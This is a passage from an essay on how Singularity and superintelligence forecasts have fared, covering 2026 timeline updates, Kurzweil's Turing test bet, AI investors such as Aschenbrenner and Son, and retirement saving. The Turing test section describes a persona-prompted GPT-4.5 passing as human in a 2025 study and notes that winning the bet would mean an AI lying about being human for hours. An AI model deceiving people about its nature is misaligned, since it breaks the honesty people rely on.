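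Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is close to what METR's figures imply, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, from August, had given such a large effect by then less than a 4 per cent chance. They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

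They extrapolated the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running, and got July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it was later when they also required a smaller effect in May.

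The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several rely on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. The forecasters did not know why their model had been wrong, and they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. Ten months earlier, the same project had pointed to 2034 for superintelligence. New evidence may justify such large revisions, but they suggest that the next one could be large too.

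Faster research may also fall short of an intelligence explosion. A speed-up of 1.7 shows that AI helps to improve AI, but progress could still slow as the easy improvements run out or chips become scarce. One of the group's methods gives superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" occurs, in which AI keeps improving its own software ever faster without more hardware. Good's idea has therefore returned under something like its old name, and it is still unknown, as it was in Vinge's 1993 paper, how fast the difficulty of further improvement rises.

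### The two eras side by side

For forecasts made from 2013 onwards, the table shows the date by which the forecasters gave a 50% chance, unless it lists another probability. Most earlier forecasters named a date without a probability.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Range or other odds | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Within 30 years | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Hardware trend |
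| Moravec, 1998 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain's raw power | 2020s | None | Brain estimate and computer prices |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Below 50% (stated in 2008) | Brain estimate and hardware trend |
| Hanson, 2000 | Economy starts to double in weeks or days | Within a century | None | Past growth modes |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | None | Computing trends and brain research |
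| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | None | Computing trends |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions | 2040–2050 | 90% by 2075 | Survey |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machines better at every task | 2061 | 10% by 2025 | Survey |
| Cotra, 2020 | Economy grows about ten times as fast | About 2050 | | Cost of training |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 | | Survey |
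| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | 15% by 2030, 60% by 2050 | Cost of training |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 | Survey |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | All occupations automatable | 2116 | 10% by 2037 | Survey |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 as the likeliest year | Medians later | Scenario, trends in computing and tasks |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | | Measured speed of AI research |
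| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually everything | Before 2028 | 35–65% | The same |

Later forecasters still extended a trend in computing power, but they added the cost of training, direct measurements of what models can do, and odds for more than one date. The odds matter most to anyone who has to act on a forecast. A person saving for retirement can use a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, but can do little with a single year that may be a best guess, a hope or a limit.

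### How the old forecasts have done

Several of the early dates have passed without the predicted events. Good expected an intelligence explosion in 1978, Yudkowsky wanted his self-improving program by 2010, and Goertzel's schedule at Webmind ended in 2007. Vinge made two forecasts in one paper. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 is still four years away. Bostrom's date of 2033 is seven years away.

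The forecasts of computer prices are easier to judge. In early 2025 Nvidia sold a graphics card for about $1,000 that could do roughly 5 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, and more than 10¹⁴ of the less precise kind that neural networks use. Moravec's prediction of 10¹⁴ instructions a second for that price in the 2020s was about right. Kurzweil's prediction of 2 × 10¹⁶ by about 2023 was around a hundred times too high.

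In a 2010 essay, Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 of them, or 86 per cent, as entirely or essentially correct, and only three as wrong. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, who had studied AI forecasts with Kaj Sotala, asked volunteers to judge the same predictions, and they accepted only about half. This is still a good result for such specific claims made ten years ahead. A larger group of volunteers judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be false. For instance, Kurzweil had expected keyboards to be rare by then.

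Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate for later dates, which is a reason for caution about 2045. But most of these predictions were about gadgets and habits, and being wrong about keyboards doesn't mean he is wrong about AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he repeated his dates of 2029 and 2045. When he first gave the 2029 date, most AI researchers would have thought it absurdly early. It is now later than the AI Futures Project's dates, though those are for a different event.

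### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil has also bet money on this date. In April 2002, he and Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made the first long-term bet administered by the Long Now Foundation. Kurzweil bet that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet that none will. The stakes are $20,000, and *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) specifies that the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice.

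The test is much harder to pass than one based on a short chat. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates by text, three people and one computer, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

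No machine has won the bet for Kurzweil yet. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. But the bet gives judges two hours, which leaves them far more chances to notice something odd.

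In 2025, forecasters still favoured Kurzweil to win his 2029 Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. At about that time, their median date for an AI passing a similar test, in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), was May 2029. Traders on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had given him a 60 per cent chance in July 2025.

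Kurzweil could lose the bet even if machines are intelligent enough to pass the Turing test. A commenter on another prediction market, *AGI When?*, pointed out that companies have little reason to train an AI to lie about being human for hours. A machine might also give itself away by knowing too much or answering too well. The test once seemed a natural endpoint, but according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), AI researchers largely abandoned it as a formal benchmark years ago. The bet's result will therefore be weak evidence about whether machines reached human-level intelligence by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted.

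### A right date for the wrong reasons

If the decisive event comes around 2029, the forecasters of 2000 will have been right about the date but mostly wrong about how it would happen. Nobody has built the brain-scanning robots that Kurzweil expected, and engineers designed today's models without a brain scan. None of the hardware came from Drexler's nanotechnology. Yudkowsky planned a carefully designed program that would then rewrite itself. Engineers instead train current models on enormous amounts of text and other data, and do not fully understand the result. AI now helps to improve AI, but mainly by writing code and running experiments for companies with thousands of employees and vast numbers of chips.

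Moravec's reasoning deserves the most credit, because programs did improve greatly once they had more computing power. Researchers also needed new ideas, including the transformer, a network design that a team at Google published in 2017 and that today's language models use. But many of the methods were decades old and worked far better on more powerful computers.

He was wrong to doubt that anyone would pay for a twenty-million-dollar machine. Companies have since spent far more than that on single training runs, because they can copy the finished model and sell its work to millions of customers at once. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or more than a millionfold in ten years. Computing per dollar doubled only about every two years, or 32-fold in ten years. Most of the remaining growth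 came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 may thus turn out right because two errors offset each other. He overestimated how fast computers would become cheaper, and he did not foresee how much companies would spend on them. Luck may also have helped, since the forecasters of his time named dates from 2005 to the end of the century, so at least one of them was likely to be close.

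## Do investors in AI today reason as Singularity believers did?

Prominent AI investors still argue, as McCluskey and Kurzweil did around 2000, that markets underestimate how fast technology will change the economy. Like Thiel in 2007, they want to own the company that wins. But they now almost never repeat in public his advice to consider only futures in which the world survives. The people who hold these beliefs now run large companies and funds, so they can put far more money behind their ideas than the Extropians could.

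### From an email list to a prospectus

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). The essay mixes the three claims that Yudkowsky had separated. The event horizon is Vinge's idea, though Altman also forecast what lay beyond it, including robots that might do real-world tasks by 2027. Like Kurzweil, he described progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical only to people looking ahead. He called AI's contribution to AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

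The next day Clark (2025) forwarded the opening to an email list, much as Molloy had passed Kurzweil's essay to the Extropians in 2001. But Altman's company was raising tens of billions of dollars, and *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the newsletter fasterplease, warned that he was "hardly a disinterested observer". Fortune (2026) reported in July that remarks by Altman and Elon Musk had renewed attention to the term.

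Anthropic has since expressed a related belief to investors. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. On 10 November 2026, it amended the filing that American companies make before first selling shares to the public, and said there that it had met this threshold. It based this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Buyers can sue over false statements in such a filing, so the claim carries more weight than it would in a blog post, although a forecast of rapid progress also helps to sell shares.

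Unlike most internet start-ups of 1999, Anthropic has large revenues. Its annualised revenue, the latest sales projected over a full year, rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. Established companies are paying for much of the equipment. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The sums are large even for these companies, and Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

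### Does the market underestimate AI?

The most detailed argument of this kind is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him. It forecast AI as intelligent as people by 2027 and superintelligence by 2030, according to *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (Cassidy, 2026). Aschenbrenner then founded a hedge fund of the same name, backed by Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

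The essay held that electricity would limit the growth of AI in America more than chips would, so the fund bought shares in power companies and Bitcoin miners (Goldman, 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). The miners already had sites with the large power connections that AI companies needed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article reporting that investors use the term "Leopold trade" for his strategy of buying shares in companies that supply data centres and betting against software companies that AI might replace.

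In a 167-page letter to his investors dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. In his model, 2027 brings as much progress as two to six years at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three years (晓静, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, 2026). He thinks share prices reflect only 0.3 to 0.6 times a normal year's progress, according to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026).

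Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to have annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion by the end of 2027, about seven times as much as now. They could reach that figure if 50,000 companies each paid $20 million a year. It is also about 3 per cent of what the world's employers pay white-collar workers, which he estimates at $30 trillion. This is a better argument than Kurzweil's in 2001, because Aschenbrenner names companies, an amount and a date, and anyone can check the prediction in a year. The argument is weakest on the speed of AI research. He expects Anthropic's model Claude to automate half of the company's research by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November, but he admits that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data.

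Kurzweil thought the whole stock market should triple, whereas Aschenbrenner expects more than 400 of the S&P 500 companies to end up with little value. Aschenbrenner's view is closer to that of McCluskey, who wrote in March 2000 that "old economy" companies would suffer and that long-term interest rates were too low. In his letter, Aschenbrenner also imagines a reader whose long-term bonds have been "wiped out".

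McCluskey and Aschenbrenner disagree about land. McCluskey thought it might keep its value while machines made ingenuity cheap. Landymore (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*, reports that Aschenbrenner expects property to lose value because robots will build anything anywhere, and gold to lose value because companies may mine asteroids in the early 2030s. McCluskey has the stronger argument about land, because robots can make buildings cheap but can't add land beside a particular beach or next door to one's family.

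The revenue forecast depends on whether AI companies can keep their prices well above their costs. Altman wrote that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. If competition pushes prices down too, most of the benefit will go to customers, as it did with Kurzweil's speech recognition software. Aschenbrenner compares the leading laboratories to makers of jet engines, which have few competitors and strong control over prices. Cassidy lists growing competition among the worries about the boom. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek charged about a seventh of OpenAI's price for comparable amounts of text, and anyone could download its model. Anthropic's sales grew enormously despite such rivals, which supports Aschenbrenner's comparison so far.

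### A good forecast and a bad July

Aschenbrenner nearly lost the fund four months before he wrote the letter. According to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026), the fund had grown to $45 billion and had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own to bet on memory chip makers and data centre companies. With that much borrowing, a 20 to 25 per cent fall in the shares wipes out the investor's own money.

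In July 2026 traders began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and shares in memory-chip makers fell by about 30 per cent. Banks demanded more collateral from Aschenbrenner's fund, which sold shares to raise it. The sales pushed prices down further, and rivals who had worked out what the fund owned bet that it would have to sell more. It then sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, for more than 10 per cent below the market price. Aschenbrenner told investors "We let you down this month" in a letter seen by Sen and Saini of Reuters.

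Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reports a loss of 65 per cent for the third quarter but a gain of 88.5 per cent for the year to September. At those rates, $100 invested in January would have grown to about $539 by the end of June, then fallen to about $188 by the end of September.

McCluskey warned in 2000 that it might be unwise to bet heavily on the Singularity before other investors noticed it. Aschenbrenner's case was worse, because many investors had noticed AI and the fund still ran out of cash. Musk commented in November that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots, but that timing matters a lot on such a volatile curve. With less debt, Aschenbrenner could have kept his shares despite being wrong about July.

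### What happened to the worlds that survive?

Altman and Son describe a future that goes well. They don't use Thiel's argument that investors can ignore futures in which markets cease to exist. Son writes that superintelligence should be "guided by wisdom", and Altman calls the Singularity gentle in his title. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

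An optimist may buy the same shares as a follower of Thiel but sees no danger, and so has no reason to pay for protection against disaster.

Aschenbrenner's reported plan to save money to buy galaxies, which Landymore repeats, is the closest recent parallel to Thiel's reasoning. The savings would have value only in futures where AI doesn't kill everyone and no superintelligence or government ignores old property rights.

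Since July, Aschenbrenner has worried more about whether the fund survives. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote in the November letter. The fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). A bad month in an otherwise ordinary world had nearly ended the fund, and Thiel's reasoning had offered no protection against that danger.

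Earlier in the year, the fund had held what looked like protection. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) analyses the fund's 13F, the quarterly list of American shares and options that large investors must publish. At the end of March, put options on chip companies made up $8.46 billion of the $13.68 billion on the list. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share falls. The $8.46 billion is the value of the shares the puts covered, not what the fund paid for the puts, and the list leaves out short sales and most foreign shares. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the puts were insurance or a bet against chipmakers.

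### Owning the winner

Thiel advised owning a piece of the winning company, and Masayoshi Son also wants to build it. In June 2025 he told shareholders that SoftBank should become the largest provider of "artificial super intelligence" within ten years, and compared this to the "winner takes all" position of companies such as Microsoft. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top ‘artificial super intelligence’ platform provider* (2025) reports that he has described such an intelligence as 10,000 times as capable as people.

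Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, compares his plan to the board game Othello, in which a player who holds the four corners can turn the game around. His corners are AI models, chips, data centres and robots. Holding all four protects SoftBank if, for example, the profits go to chipmakers instead of AI laboratories, but he still has to choose the right company in each. For models he chose OpenAI, while Aschenbrenner's largest private investment was Anthropic. If only one company wins, at least one of the two investors is wrong. Altman, of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence should not be "too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

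Son also thinks investors undervalue SoftBank. In June 2026 he put its holdings at ¥74 trillion net of debt, twice the market value of its shares. But investors often price holding companies below the sum of their parts, for instance because they doubt the value of unlisted stakes or fear what the manager will buy next. Son wants the holdings to reach ¥1 quadrillion by 2042, which requires growth of about 18 per cent a year. Over the previous 16 years they grew 25-fold, or about 22 per cent a year. So although he expects superintelligence, he is aiming for slower growth than SoftBank has already had. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, the economy grows by 45 per cent a year, and a company growing at Son's target rate would soon fall far behind it.

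At the shareholders' meeting that month, Son called talk of a bubble "an insult to AI", according to DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* (2026). In *CEO Message*, he argues that a time traveller would go back to the early days of the internet and buy Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Vinge had also joked about profiting from time travel, but Son's traveller already knows which companies survived. Naam's 1997 list included Microsoft, but also Netscape and Compaq. Even Microsoft's shares took until 2016 to pass their December 1999 peak.

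Unlike Google in 2001, Anthropic has offered its shares to the public, but only after early backers had made much of the gain. Aschenbrenner's fund invested in early 2025, and he says its stake has since risen about 14.8-fold in value.

Aschenbrenner's results resemble those of Thiel, who lost money for clients at Clarium but made a fortune from Facebook. An investor in Aschenbrenner's fund told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner had chosen a hedge fund because AI would affect the whole world economy, so he needed the largest and most liquid markets. Losses in those markets nearly ruined the fund, while the private stake in Anthropic kept its value. Nobody could demand that either man sell his private shares because of one bad month.

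### The autumn sell-off

AI shares fell again in October and November 2026. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that Aschenbrenner had bought back into AI just before. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November to 24,315, about 12 per cent below its October record. It stood at 24,187 after another fall on 4 December, according to the news agency Xinhua. An index of chip shares had lost a quarter of its value in two months. These losses are still much smaller than those in the crash of 2000 to 2002.

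Reuters gave three reasons for the fall in tech stocks on 5 November 2026 (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). Investors doubted that companies could finance their plans, doubted that the spending would earn enough, and feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres. All three reasons could hold even if AI keeps improving. METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic on the same day.

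A forecast about a technology can be right even when the shares are far too expensive. Internet use, for example, kept growing through the crash that followed 2000. Cassidy draws on the historian Charles Kindleberger, who divided speculative manias into stages that begin with a real change, such as an important invention. In August 2026 Cassidy thought AI might be passing from "mania" to "distress". Even if it was, AI could still be as important as its backers believe.

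The fall is weak evidence against the forecast. If an investor thought near and distant superintelligence equally likely before the fall, and thinks such a fall has a 30 per cent chance of happening if superintelligence is near and a 40 per cent chance if it is far away, the investor should now put the chance that it is near at 43 per cent. Sales are a more direct test, at least of Aschenbrenner's forecast. If OpenAI and Anthropic have annualised revenue of only $200 billion at the end of 2027, he will have been badly wrong.

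Falling asset prices could also delay the technology itself, as in Vinge's 2007 scenario for the end of Moore's law, because AI companies can't keep buying more chips if lenders won't finance them. The crash of 2000 mattered less to Moravec's forecast, which only required ordinary computers to keep getting cheaper.

### Should a believer save for retirement?

The Extropians who met to discuss their savings in 1997 all agreed that they had to save. Some people who expect transformative AI now disagree, for opposite reasons. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he didn't put money into his pension plan because he didn't "expect the world to be around." In January 2026 Musk told Peter Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University, that saving for retirement in ten or twenty years "won't matter" because AI would make everything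 abundant.

Both men assume that savings will be useless, but savings would be valuable in at least two other futures. In one, AI changes the world more slowly than they expect, and people still grow old and need an income. In the other, AI makes the economy very rich but human labour nearly worthless. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a 2024 essay by the writer L Rudolf L, argues that people without capital would then lose most of their influence, because machines could replace them. Musk's view holds only if governments or owners share the new wealth with everyone.

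An unequal boom is a reason to own assets that share in the growth, though not necessarily to save a great deal. If savings grew as fast as an economy expanding by 45 per cent a year, $10,000 would become about $411,000 in ten years. But a savings account might not share in that growth, and Aschenbrenner thinks most of today's large companies would not either.

A 35-year-old who saves $5,000 a year at a real return of 4 per cent will have about $280,000 at 65. Someone who wrongly expects the Singularity soon and waits five years to start saving will have about $208,000. To catch up, they would have to save about $6,700 a year for the remaining 25 years. A short delay is therefore affordable, but someone who never starts will have no savings at 65.

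A cautious believer can keep saving but put some of the money where it is easy to reach. Withdrawals from American pension plans before the age of 59½ usually incur a 10 per cent penalty. The penalty matters more to someone who expects to need the money, or to have no use for it, by 2035.
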